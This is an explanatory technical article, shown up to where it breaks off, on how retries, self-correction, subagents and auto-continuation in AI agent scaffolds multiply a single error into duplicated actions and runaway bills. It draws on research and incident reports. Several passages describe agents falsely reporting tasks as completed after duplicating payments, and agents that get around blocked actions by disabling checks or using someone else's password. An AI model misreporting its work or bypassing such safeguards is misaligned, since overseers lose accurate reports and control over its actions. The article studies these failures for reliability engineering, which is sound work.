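# How retry loops and auto-continuation multiply a single AI agent error

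## How agent loops work and how they multiply an error

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, with the results of earlier steps available at each later one. Typical tools are a command line, a web browser, a database and a mailbox. The model only turns one piece of text into another, so it needs an ordinary computer program around it, called the scaffold (many engineers call it a harness). The scaffold builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model requests and decides whether to call the model again. A step is one model call, the action it requests and the result. A run is the whole sequence of steps from when the task is set until the agent stops.

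Scaffolds loop because the model needs the output of one command before it can sensibly choose the next, and because steps fail and a loop gives the agent a chance to recover. Suppose each step fails 10% of the time. A run of twenty steps that stops at the first failure then succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. If the scaffold instead tries each step up to three times, and the tries fail independently, a step fails outright with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, and the run succeeds 98% of the time. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the general formula $[1-(1-\delta)^r]^k$ for the probability that a run succeeds, where $\delta$ is the success chance per try, $r$ is the maximum number of tries per step and $k$ is the number of steps.

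That result depends mostly on the assumption that the tries fail independently. If every failure comes from a misreading of the task that all the tries share, three tries fail as often as one, and the rate stays at 10%. If half of the failures come from a shared misreading, no number of retries gets the rate below 5%. Each retry still costs money and may change something in the world.

### The loop, step by step

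Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for a software kit that runs the same loop as the company's own coding agent, Claude Code, describe essentially one cycle:

1. The scaffold builds the input: standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and, after the first step, the history of the run so far.
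2. It calls the model, which returns text, a request for one or more tool calls, or both.
3. It runs the tools, subject to whatever permission rules the developer has set.
4. It appends the request and the tool's output to the history.
5. It decides whether to continue. In both products the basic rule is that a response with a tool call starts another round, and a response with only text ends the loop.

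Anthropic works through an example in which the user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and reruns the tests. They now pass, and the agent returns a text-only message saying so. The scaffold ends the run because that message contains no tool call. The basic loop would also have ended if the model had sent the same message while the tests were still failing, and it would have continued if the model had kept requesting tool calls. Anthropic's kit lets a developer cap the number of steps and the money spent, but neither cap applies by default. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated how often developers leave out such limits in 6,549 agent projects.

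### Four structures built on the loop

A retry is another attempt at a failed step, and it can occur at two places in the loop. The scaffold, or a network library beneath it, can resend a failed request during item 2 or 3 without any notice to the model. An error message can also appear in the model's input at the next round, and the model then requests the same call again. The difference matters for diagnosis because the first kind leaves no trace in the history the model works from.

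A self-correction loop runs between items 4 and 1. The scaffold adds an error message, a score or a critique to the history and asks the model to revise its work. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, note that such methods help when the agent reasoned badly or picked the wrong tool, but not when an action succeeded and its confirmation was lost. In that case the agent has no mistake to correct, and a second attempt duplicates the action.

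In a planner-executor split, one model call sets the plan and other calls carry it out, often each in its own loop. Anthropic's version is the subagent, a second agent that the first one (the parent) starts for part of a task. A subagent starts without the parent's conversation history and returns only its final response. This keeps the parent's input short, but any problem in the subagent's loop reaches the parent only if the final response mentions it.

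Auto-continuation changes item 5 by having the scaffold prompt the model to continue when it would otherwise stop. The test scaffold in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) used a mild form. After a response with no tool call, it asked the model to continue or finish, and it ended the run after three such responses. In the strong form, a run-until-done mode, the run ends only when a completion test passes or the model declares the task finished.

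These structures can be nested. For example, a run-until-done program can restart a planner whose executors each run a self-correction loop, and that loop can call tools that retry automatically. A different team may have written each layer.

### The same action happens again

Amplification here means harm or cost beyond what the first error would have caused if the run had stopped there. The simplest kind is repetition, and how much it matters depends on the action. An idempotent action, such as setting an invoice's status to "paid", has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Sending a payment or an email is not idempotent.

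When an agent's payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request never executed, executed but the reply was lost, or is still in transit. Li built six simulated services with these faults and ran nine models available in September 2026 through 25,930 test episodes, grading each episode against a ledger of what had actually happened. When just the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they looked up the current state before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because the lookup found nothing and they sent the request again.

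Better reasoning does not close this gap, as Li shows in a short proof. An agent that always completes the task when the original request is lost must resend at some point. If the original is only very late, the agent has observed exactly the same things up to that point, so it resends in that case too, and both requests go through. The only ways to avoid this are to know how long a request can stay in transit, to accept that the task will sometimes be left undone or handed to a human, or to change the service.

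The service can be changed to accept an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. The service then executes at most one request per label, however many copies arrive. When Li made every service accept keys and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

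Turning on automatic retries in the network layer cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Li injected the faults on purpose, so these rates apply once a fault has occurred and don't measure how often agents double-charge customers in ordinary use.

Mansoor and colleagues ran a much smaller simulation, with one small model and two office tasks, and got duplicates in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on how often faults occurred. Their baseline prompt told the agent to retry without checking, so those figures reflect that instruction more than the model's default behavior. In a follow-up test, agents that checked the state after an ambiguous failure and then did not retry succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with about 72% for agents that checked and then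 retried when the check suggested it. The gap is small, but a retry does risk another fault.

When layers of a system each retry failed requests, their attempts multiply. If layer $i$ makes up to $a_i$ attempts, one request at the top can cause up to $a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_L$ attempts at the bottom. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, gives the standard example. The code in the user's browser, the frontend server and the backend server each retry three times, so each makes up to four attempts, and one click can cause $4^3 = 64$ attempts on the database. This worst case requires a failure that persists. If each database call failed independently 10% of the time, the same three layers would average about 1.1 calls per click. Nested retries therefore add little load when failures are random, but they can add a lot when a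 request can never succeed, such as a malformed one. This is why Google advises clients never to retry errors of that kind.

An agent adds at least one more layer of retries, because the model can choose to repeat a call after the software beneath it has stopped retrying. The code doesn't have to set how many times the model does this, so one of the factors multiplied to get the total number of attempts may have no fixed value.

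At the scale of a whole service, the same arithmetic produces a retry storm. Google's example is a backend that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients resend those a second later on top of the new traffic, so it then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then 300, and so on. The backend spends a growing share of its work on requests that will fail. If it crashes, its traffic moves to the remaining servers and crashes them too. Lowering new traffic to 9,000 requests a second, which the backend could handle before, may not end the storm, because retries can keep it overloaded.

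### Each repetition costs more than the one before

Agents differ from ordinary retrying software in one respect that drives the bill. Item 1 of the loop sends the history again at every step. If the input starts at $S$ tokens (the word fragments in which providers meter text) and each step adds $g$ tokens, then $n$ steps send

$$nS + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in all. With a 10,000-token start and 2,000 tokens added per step, 10 steps send 190,000 tokens and 100 steps send 10.9 million. Ten times the steps cost 57 times the input. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports the same quadratic growth for single agents on long tasks. A single clumsy result keeps adding to the total as well: a 5,000-token error dump that enters the history at step 10 of a 100-step run goes to the model 90 more times, which makes 450,000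 tokens.

Prompt caching takes much of the sting out of this. The provider keeps the computation it has done for the opening stretch of a prompt and reuses it if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Since an agent's new input is normally its old input with something added at the end, nearly all of it qualifies. *Context Has a Price* (2026) writes the cost of a run as

$$U + cC + pO$$

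where $U$ counts fresh input tokens, $C$ cached input tokens and $O$ output tokens, while $c$ and $p$ are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to a fresh one. The table applies this to the example above. It assumes that a cached token costs a tenth of a fresh one, a ratio chosen for illustration since real prices differ, and it leaves out the output.

| Steps | Size of the last prompt | Input tokens sent in total | Cost with caching, in fresh-token equivalents |
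| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 44,200 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million | 392,200 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million | 1.28 million |

At 100 steps, caching cuts the input bill to about an eighth. Bolin notes that with cache hits, computation grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. The price still grows faster than the number of steps if the provider charges for cached tokens. In the table, ten times as many steps cost 29 times as much with caching. Bolin lists changes during a run that break the match between old and new prompts, such as a different set of tools or a different working directory. He also describes an early Codex bug that lost cache hits because the program listed its tools in an inconsistent order.

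Measured runs look much like the arithmetic. In the coding sessions behind *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), which averaged 13 steps, cached text made up 94.1% of all input, and a full experimental run handled about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models from 2025 four times each on 500 software repair tasks and found that input made up most of the cost even with caching. On the same task, the more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next but did not improve with further spending. All eight models failed 100 of the tasks, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai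 and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. Their data fit that explanation, though tasks that every model fails are presumably also longer.

Many scaffolds shorten the history once it passes a set size, usually by having a model summarise the older part. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that this threshold limits the size of each prompt but not the total for the run. With prompts held under 50,000 tokens, an agent stuck in a loop still sends up to 50,000 more at every step. The summary also replaces text that the provider had cached, so much of the next call's input is billed at the uncached price.

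### The error stays in the history and later steps build on it

A stored error is harder to notice than a repeated action, which at least leaves duplicates that someone can count. Suppose an agent mistakes a column of prices in cents for dollars at step 3 and saves a converted table. Steps 4 to 40 read the table, compute totals and write a report, and each of them may be correct given its input. No step fails, so no retry starts, and the damage from the first mistake grows with every piece of work that depends on it. When the scaffold later condenses the history, the summary may well keep the wrong total but omit the evidence against it. Anthropic similarly warns that instructions from early in a run may be lost in a summary.

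Failed attempts stay in the history too, and Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that they make the next attempt worse. Yang starts from a published result for Verdent, a commercial coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three consecutive tries. If the tries had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model assigns a higher error rate to every attempt after a failure. Fitted to these figures, the model gives those attempts an 11.3% chance of success and a per-step error rate about seven times the original. Yang also cites a practitioners' report of agents that kept calling the same wrong web address because their earlier attempts at it were still in the input.

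The shortfall is real, but Yang's explanation for it is weakly supported. Yang chose the model's one free parameter to match the second figure, so the close fit is not a test of the model. The same two figures fit equally well without contamination if about 19 in 100 tasks are beyond this agent on every try and each try at the rest fails independently about 6% of the time. Yang's other data favour this alternative. A second agent, USEagent, started afresh on each attempt, so no failed history could mislead it. Its success rate rose from 33.2% with one try to 49.5% within five, whereas independent tries would have given 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to some tasks being harder than others. The paper's advice to clear the history before a retry, which it calls always beneficial, therefore follows from the model's own assumption. The model also leaves out that clearing the history discards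 whatever the failed attempt revealed.

Attempts by the same agent are far from independent, and telling the agent about its mistake does not reliably fix this. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), a study of an agent framework for education, the system drew a lesson from each failure and carried it forward to later tasks. It failed 142 times over 500 tasks, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure. Two failures counted as similar if a text-similarity score between their error descriptions passed a threshold, so the figure is rough. It also concerns different tasks rather than repeated tries at the same one.

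### Each failure prompts a riskier attempt

When a step fails, the model gets the failure as input and usually produces something different. Anthropic describes this for blocked actions, where the agent receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach is often what the user wants, but it may also involve running a broader command, switching off a check, or using someone else's password found in a file.

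Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance ($p = 0.02$) of including an unsafe act. Over $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one unsafe act is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 18% after 10 attempts and 64% after 50, even though the model hasn't changed. An evaluation that gave the agent one attempt per task would measure only the 2% risk.

The 64% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, but this time the assumption may overstate the risk. If an agent either has the bad idea at the start of a run or never has it, fifty attempts carry the same 2% risk as one. When the risk per attempt holds steady, the risk for a real run probably falls somewhere between 2% and 64%. But the risk per attempt may rise, because the agent tries the safe options first and runs out of them as they fail. If it starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each failure, ten attempts give a 49% chance of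 an unsafe act.

The stopping rule has a similar effect. A run-until-done mode makes the agent try again whenever it reports that it cannot proceed, and accepts any result that passes the completion test. If the agent can pass only by getting around an obstacle it should have respected, the loop rejects every attempt that stops at the obstacle and accepts the first that gets around it.

### The error spreads to parallel agents

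A planner that has misread a task passes the misreading to every executor it starts. Ten executors with four attempts each make 40 wrong actions from one wrong sentence. Because they work at the same time, a person watching has less time to step in. The executors' errors share one cause, so comparing their answers will not reveal the misreading.

The planner may see little of this. A subagent in Anthropic's kit returns only its final response, and Li's agents, which worked alone, reported completion in nine out of ten episodes with a duplicated action. If executors report the same way, the planner receives success messages and bases the next stage on them.

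Parallel agents also cause each other's retries. Mansoor and colleagues list stale conflicts among the common tool failures. In a stale conflict, an agent's action fails because another agent has changed the record since the first one read it. The first agent then tries again, and its new write can make a third agent's information out of date. When many agents share one service, a brief outage can also make them all retry at the same moment. Google advises ordinary clients to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that their retries do not arrive together. This works when code schedules the retries, but a model that decides for itself to call the tool again does not follow such a schedule unless the scaffold imposes one.

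## An accounting agent that made 15,000 calls in an hour

The evidence above comes mostly from arithmetic and from tests in which researchers injected the faults. In September 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response and security consulting arm, published a case from a working business. Most of its report, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), is about attackers, but this case involved none. According to Help Net Security's news summary of the report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to other programs, here ones that charge for use) in less than an hour. The calls ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

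*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the loop began at a global financial-services provider, which had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent had direct read and write access to internal billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for a missing entry), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, and every attempt set off more paid calls.

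Churchill, who writes the newsletter of Workloft Labs, a company that runs its own fleet of agents, credits all of this to Mandiant's report. Help Net Security's summary covers only the loop, the calls, the bill and the disruption, so those facts are better supported than the null value, the failed tool and the write access, which come only from Churchill's retelling. Neither account gives the company's name, the model, the design of the scaffold or what finally stopped the run.

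Gaps like these are common. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold counts 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. Only 24% of the disclosures (about 14) fully explained the root cause, and 12% (about 7) gave the exact model and version.

### What the figures imply about the calls

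The bill works out to about $3.30 a call, and the agent made about 250 calls a minute, or slightly more than four a second. Because it made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour, the true price per call was probably a little lower and the true speed a little higher.

The accounting agent's average call was expensive. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* includes an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks. In a long session with a growing history, the cost per turn rises from about a tenth of a cent on the first turn to about 50 cents by turn 100. The accounting agent's average call cost nearly seven times as much as that hundredth turn. If the whole charge was for model input at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the average call sent about 670,000 tokens. An agent could reach that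 size by putting a large extract of a ledger into every prompt. However, accounts of the incident refer only to "API calls" and "cloud charges", so part of the bill may have come from database queries or paid data services.

A theft case suggests that the accounting agent's cost per call and speed are both plausible. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's researchers describe a criminal who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call and more than 1,000 calls a minute, so AI providers will evidently serve expensive calls to one customer much faster than the accounting agent made them.

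The speed is harder to square with the basic agent loop, which makes one model call at a time. At 250 calls a minute, each call would have 0.24 seconds, far too little for a model to read a long prompt and write a reply. Many calls must have been in progress at once. The average number in progress is the rate of new calls multiplied by the time each one takes:

$$L = \lambda W$$

At 4.2 calls a second, about 42 calls would be running at any moment if each took 10 seconds, and about 125 if each took 30 seconds.

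One of several possible explanations is that retries in the underlying software multiplied the agent's requests. If each request passed through three layers that made four attempts each, as in Google's example, about 234 requests from the model would have caused 15,000 calls. That is about one request every 15 seconds, an ordinary pace for an agent. This explanation works only if the services charged for failed calls, which not all services do.

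The calls may also have branched, which could be what Churchill meant by a "recursive reasoning loop". If every attempt starts two more, the total after fourteen generations is $2^{14} - 1 = 16,383$ calls, and fourteen generations fit easily into an hour. The security company Forcepoint simulated something similar with a research agent. Every source the agent consulted returned a list of further topics to look up, and the agent followed them until it reached the demonstration's cap of 500 tool calls. The company using the accounting agent might also have run many copies of it on different records at once. The published facts do not show which of these happened.

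At this rate, the charges came to more than $800 a minute. A manager who checked the spending after ten minutes would already have lost over $8,000. Churchill uses this point to criticize billing dashboards, which show a cost only after the company has incurred it.

### What the first error cost and what the loop added

If the run had stopped when the formatting tool failed, the company would have had one unreconciled ledger record, a bill of a few dollars and, if the scaffold was set up to send one, a message asking an accountant to look at the record. Ten attempts at the average price would have cost about $33. More than 99.9% of the calls, and almost all of the $50,000 cost, came after the tenth attempt.

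The agent had good reason to try again once or twice, since tools often fail for reasons that pass. But each failure is also evidence about the cause. Say that a temporary fault and a permanent one are equally likely at first, and that a retry succeeds 90% of the time if the fault is temporary. After $k$ failed retries, the probability that the fault is temporary is

$$\frac{0.1^k}{1 + 0.1^k}$$

This is 9% after one failed retry and 0.1% after three. The agent was apparently varying its corrections, so a new one might have worked where an old one had failed. That makes some attempts beyond the third reasonable, but thousands of them are hard to justify.

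It is also unclear which event was the first error. The bad value was in the ledger before the agent read it. The tool then failed on it, but a tool that rejects malformed data may be doing its job. According to Churchill, the agent's own mistake was to treat the failure as a reason to try harder instead of handing the record to a person. Churchill is right that no amount of simulated attacks would have caught the problem, because nobody attacked the system, but an ordinary test with a few malformed records would have had a good chance of finding it.

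The disruption to live transactions is the part of the harm that nobody has measured. Churchill attributes it to write access, and argues that a reconciliation agent needed to read ledgers and at most propose changes. That may well be right, but a loop can also block other work without writing anything. PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls on agents' tool calls, lists exhausted rate limits as one effect in *Runaway Tool Loops*, an entry in its catalogue of agent failures. The agent uses up the requests that a service allows, and the service then turns legitimate traffic away.

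The difference affects how much cleanup is needed. If the agent wrote wrong values into a billing database, staff have to find and reverse each one, and other systems may already have acted on them. If it only overloaded a shared service, the trouble mostly ended when the loop did. Neither account gives the number of transactions affected or mentions any wrong entries.

### A journalist's Codex bill and the missing brake

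Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes a much smaller loop on his own computer in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026). After a software glitch erased his chats in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent reviewed the same data over and over while he was travelling in Europe, and he was not checking it remotely because he had a poor connection. He came home to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

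Albergotti mentions no error message, and each review of the data may have succeeded. If so, a limit on retries would not have stopped the agent, because it was repeating a successful step rather than retrying a failed one. PolicyLayer describes a similar loop, in which the goal is so vague that no result ever counts as finished, but the accounting agent had a definite goal that it could not reach.

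The cause is poorly established. Codex told Albergotti that the agent had taken the prompt "too literally", and he notes that Codex had written that prompt. A model's account of an earlier run is only as reliable as the records it can read, and a model can produce a plausible reason without any records. The charges are much better supported than this diagnosis because Albergotti reports them from his own bill. He got no refund, and the article contains no explanation from OpenAI.

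Albergotti was paying for the extra usage with prepaid credit, which limits a loop even if nobody intended it to. When the balance reaches zero, the next call fails and the agent stops. Automatic top-up removes that limit. Whenever the balance runs low, the billing system charges the card, and the agent keeps running without anyone deciding that it should. The top-up is in effect a form of auto-continuation, but a developer examining the agent's scaffold would not find it because it is in the billing system.

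The charges came to just under $500 at $5 each, or nearly 100 top-ups, and the run would have halted at any one of them if that top-up had required Albergotti's approval. With top-ups switched off, the loop could have spent only his remaining credit. OpenAI let users limit how often top-ups happened, but Albergotti had never set a limit. A limit would only have slowed the loss, since one top-up a day would still have cost $70 if he had been away for two weeks.

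Speed explains most of the difference between his bill and the accounting agent's. At its worst, Codex spent a little over $100 in a day, while the accounting agent spent that much about every seven seconds. The cost of a loop is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time until something stops it, so a high rate or a long run can make it large. At the same rate, the accounting agent would have spent $3 million between Friday evening and Monday morning, about 60 hours.

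### The $47,000 loop between two agents

Articles about runaway agents often repeat a larger story. In the usual version, as told by PolicyLayer, a company ran four market research agents in November 2025. They were built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, and exchanged messages through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. One agent, the Analyzer, wrote an analysis, and another, the Verifier, asked for further analysis. Each time the Analyzer supplied it, the Verifier asked for more. This went on for 11 days and cost $47,000.

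The story traces back to posts on Medium and dev.to, where anyone can publish, and several of them tell it in the first person. PolicyLayer concluded that the posts appear to share one original author, and it found no named victim or conventional incident report. It marks the story as partly verified and judges that the dollar figure "appears to be genuine", but its only evidence is that the posts agree with one another, which posts derived from one author would do even if that author were wrong.

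The details are also inconsistent. The story lists weekly spending of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 before the shutdown at $47,000. Eleven days can overlap at most three calendar weeks, so four weekly totals do not fit. Even if the $127 was normal spending from a week before the loop, the four figures total only $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 unaccounted for. If $47,000 is instead the total for a fifth week, the episode lasted well over 11 days. An honest writer could have garbled the timeline, but someone copying the amounts from an invoice would be less likely to.

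The rate of spending is believable. $47,000 over 264 hours is $178 an hour. At OWASP's 50 cents for a late turn in a long session, that is 356 turns an hour, or about one every ten seconds, which two agents replying to each other without a pause could manage. The loop could have happened as described, but there is no good evidence that it did, so the $47,000 should not count as a measured cost.

### The $1.6 million weekend

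The other story, about contract reviews, appears in Zuplo's *API Cost Protection*, which credits it to a March 2026 article in SD Times, a trade magazine for software developers. An unnamed enterprise had an AI service that reviewed contracts at a cost of $1.58 each. It opened the service to agents through MCP, a standard that lets agents call outside tools. On a Friday evening, an agent hit a timeout and began to retry. The service processed one document more than 1,000 times, and the weekend's bill for a batch of 1,000 contracts reached $1.6 million.

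The mechanism is sound, and it is the same as the lost reply in Li's experiments, except that each retry costs money. The review always takes longer than the agent will wait, so every retry fails in the same way, and the service charges for each review. One contract could easily go through 1,000 reviews, at a cost of $1,580.

At $1.58 per attempt, 1,000 attempts on one contract cost $1,580. Multiplying that by 1,000 contracts gives $1.58 million, but only if every contract in the batch looped about as long as the one in the story. Zuplo's opening lines describe a single agent that retries a $1.58 call over a thousand times and owes $1.6 million by Monday, which is too high by a factor of 1,000. Because the total is a unit price multiplied by two round numbers, it looks more like an illustration than an amount on an invoice.

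Zuplo's claim about rate limits also casts doubt on the story. It says the gateway, the software that checks requests before they reach the service, approved every call and the agent stayed within its rate limits. Derric Gilling, whose analysis Zuplo quotes, writes that "a slow retry loop passes every rate limit while burning money for hours". That is a fair point about a single contract, which would have needed only about one attempt every four minutes, but a million calls between Friday evening and Monday morning is about 265 a minute from one customer. The sample rate limit that Zuplo prints on the same page allows each user 500 requests an hour. That limit would have allowed 31,500 reviews over a 63-hour weekend, at a cost of about $50,000. For the story to be true as told, the enterprise must have allowed one customer about 30 times that hourly limit on a service that cost $1.58 per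 request.

Zuplo's companion example is much easier to check, though it involves a theft rather than a loop. Zuplo attributes it to The Register, a technology news site. A three-person startup in Mexico lost control of a key for Google's Gemini models and received a bill of $82,314.44 for 48 hours of use, against its usual $180 a month. The account includes an exact amount, a normal bill for comparison and a customer who disputed the charge with Google, all of which the contract story lacks.

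As far as it can be traced, the $1.6 million figure comes from one article about why simple API gateways fail when the customers are agents, and from companies that repeat it. Zuplo sells an API gateway with spending controls, so it has a commercial reason to pass the story on. The figure may have begun as a worked example that later writers mistook for a real event. At most, the story illustrates how a timeout can make one $1.58 review cost $1,580.

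## Loops without an effective limit in 6,549 agent projects

None of the accounts of these bills includes the scaffold's code, so outsiders cannot check whether a limit was missing or failed to apply. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published an analyser that reads an agent project's source code, without running it, to find loops that nothing is guaranteed to stop. They applied it to 6,549 GitHub projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them.

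They call the fault an infinite agentic loop. A feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps, and no effective condition ends it. A feedback path is any route by which the result of one round leads to another, such as an ordinary loop in the code, a retry handler or a pair of agents that answer each other. "Infinite" means only that nothing in the code guarantees an end. Most runs probably finish after a round or two, because the model usually produces what the program is waiting for.

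### When a limit does not cover the loop

An effective limit is a cap on steps, time, retries or spending that applies to the repeating path and works whether or not the model stops on its own. A project can have a limit that does not meet both conditions.

Hou and colleagues describe a capped agent inside an uncapped loop. Suppose an agent writes a report, and a second model call evaluates it and sends it back until it is good enough. If the developer has capped the agent at 10 steps, each draft takes at most 10 model calls, but nothing limits the number of drafts, so 200 rejected drafts can take 2,000 calls. A cap on the number of drafts would limit the loop.

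A limit on an agent's outer loop can also miss a loop inside it. LangGraph, a framework made by LangChain, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code. Its recursion limit stops a run that exceeds a set number of steps, and LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* documentation describes this as protection against infinite loops. The limit does stop the cycle in LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT*, where node A leads to node B and back again. But LangGraph counts each run of a node as one step, according to the tutorial site Machine Learning Plus. If a developer writes a loop inside a single node, a thousand rounds of it should count as one step, so the recursion limit would not stop the loop.

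An exit condition doesn't limit a loop if the model controls it. The study's main example, from a public project called bisheng, has a visible exit condition of this kind.

### A web search that can always be followed by another

Bisheng can call Moonshot AI's Kimi models, which come with a web-search tool that Moonshot runs. Bisheng uses the basic agent loop. It adds each search request and a tool message to the history, calls the model again, and stops when a reply contains no tool request.

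The runaway loop starts when the model mistakenly requests another search instead of answering or giving up. If it is looking for a number that no website contains, it can rephrase the query indefinitely, and each new query may look as reasonable as the last.

Kimi's developer documentation contains nearly the same loop as sample code, also without a cap. According to its guide to tool calls, the model typically needs more than one call per question, first to search and then to fetch the pages it found. In the documentation's sample run, one search added 13,046 tokens to the model's input, and Moonshot also charges a fee for every search. If each search added that much, 76 searches would nearly fill Kimi K3's one-million-token input, and the program would by then have sent about 38 million input tokens in total. The next call or so would fail because the input was too long, so the growing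 history does limit the loop, but only by accident and at a high price.

Bisheng's loop can go wrong in a second way. If the model requests any tool other than web search, the code exits the inner loop, which goes through the tool requests, but not the outer loop, which calls the model. In the code as Hou and colleagues print it, the program then adds nothing to the history, so the model receives the same input again and may well make the same request. Because the history doesn't grow, it never gets long enough to stop the loop by accident. The request may not be a mistake, since the developer may have given the model other tools. Moonshot's sample code avoids the problem by adding an error message to the history when it does not recognise a tool.

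### How the analyser finds these loops

The analyser first parses a project's Python files and extracts facts about loops and retry handlers, model and tool calls, data that accumulates from round to round, limits, and exits. For bisheng, the important facts are the outer loop, its condition, the model call inside it, and the line that adds to the history.

Many agent loops don't look like loops in the source code. A LangGraph developer only declares which node follows which, and the framework runs the loop. In AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, the developer starts a group chat and the agents take turns. Hou and colleagues therefore built descriptions of how eight frameworks behave into the analyser, which uses them to translate such declarations into the same kinds of facts.

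The analyser builds a graph from these facts. The nodes are things like loops, model calls and history updates, and the edges are the ways execution can pass from one to another. A feedback path shows up as a strongly connected component, a set of nodes in which execution can get from any one to any other. The analyser keeps a component if execution can reach it from the agent's entry point and it contains expensive calls or growing data. It drops loops that serve routine purposes, such as reading a list of results page by page.

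Next, for each remaining path, it identifies what decides whether the loop continues, which may be a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or the state of an outside system. It then looks for a limit on that decision or on a part of the program that contains the whole path. The check is lenient because it accepts both a framework's default limit and a limit set in the project's configuration, even though whoever runs the agent could set the configured limit far too high.

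In the last stage, the language model GPT-5.5 gets the relevant code for each candidate and may suggest removing the candidate, for example because the loop belongs to a test or has a limit that the earlier stages missed. The model cannot add candidates, and the analyser accepts a removal only if the code supports the reason.

Of the 6,549 projects, 264 contained 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 cut these to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers then inspected each alert independently, agreed on 94.6% and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 alerts as failures, a precision of 91.9%.

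Each of the six false alarms involved a loop with a limit that was hard to find. In one, the framework's default limited the loop to three rounds. In two others, the step limit or a counter was outside the body of the loop. A developer reviewing the same code could easily miss these limits too, or make the opposite mistake of assuming that a nearby limit stops the loop when it doesn't.

The language model did most of the sorting, and its results varied between runs. Hou and colleagues ran the whole analysis three times on the 264 projects. Each run had the same 340 candidates, of which the model kept 74, 73 and 70 as alerts, including 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. Ten alerts in the third run were not among the 68 confirmed failures. At most six of those can be the known false alarms from the first run, so the model must have discarded at least four of them in that run. The researchers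 describe checking the first run's 74 alerts by hand, but not the 266 candidates the model discarded, so the discarded candidates may include real failures.

### The 68 confirmed failures

Hou and colleagues sorted the failures by the kind of path that repeats:

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
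| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from a delegated agent or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

The first three patterns account for 47 of the 68 failures. The seven re-entry failures come from only two projects, so they may reflect the habits of two development teams. LangGraph and AutoGen projects contain 45 of the failures, but the study does not report how many sampled projects use each framework, so these two may just be the most common in the sample.

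Hou and colleagues list a missing strong limit as a root cause of all 68 failures, but this follows from their definition, since a loop with such a limit would not have counted. More informatively, the model's output determined when to stop in 26 cases, and a tool's result controlled the retry in 28.

Of the failures, 65 could run up the bill for model calls, 65 could tie up the model service and make other users wait, 19 could make the history too long for the model's input, and five could use up the request allowance of an outside tool. A failure can fall into several of these groups, which all concern resources. Hou and colleagues also warn that these loops can repeat side effects on outside systems, such as database updates, but they do not count the failures that could do this. The study is therefore much better evidence about runaway bills than about duplicated payments or messages.

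### Two loops that ask again after a bad answer

The other two code examples both begin with a badly formed answer from the model. In LiteRAG, a planner asks the model for a plan and tries to parse the reply into a structure the program can use. If the reply is in the wrong format and parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again. It also asks again if the plan parses but fails the program's check. Nothing caps the number of attempts, the time or the tokens.

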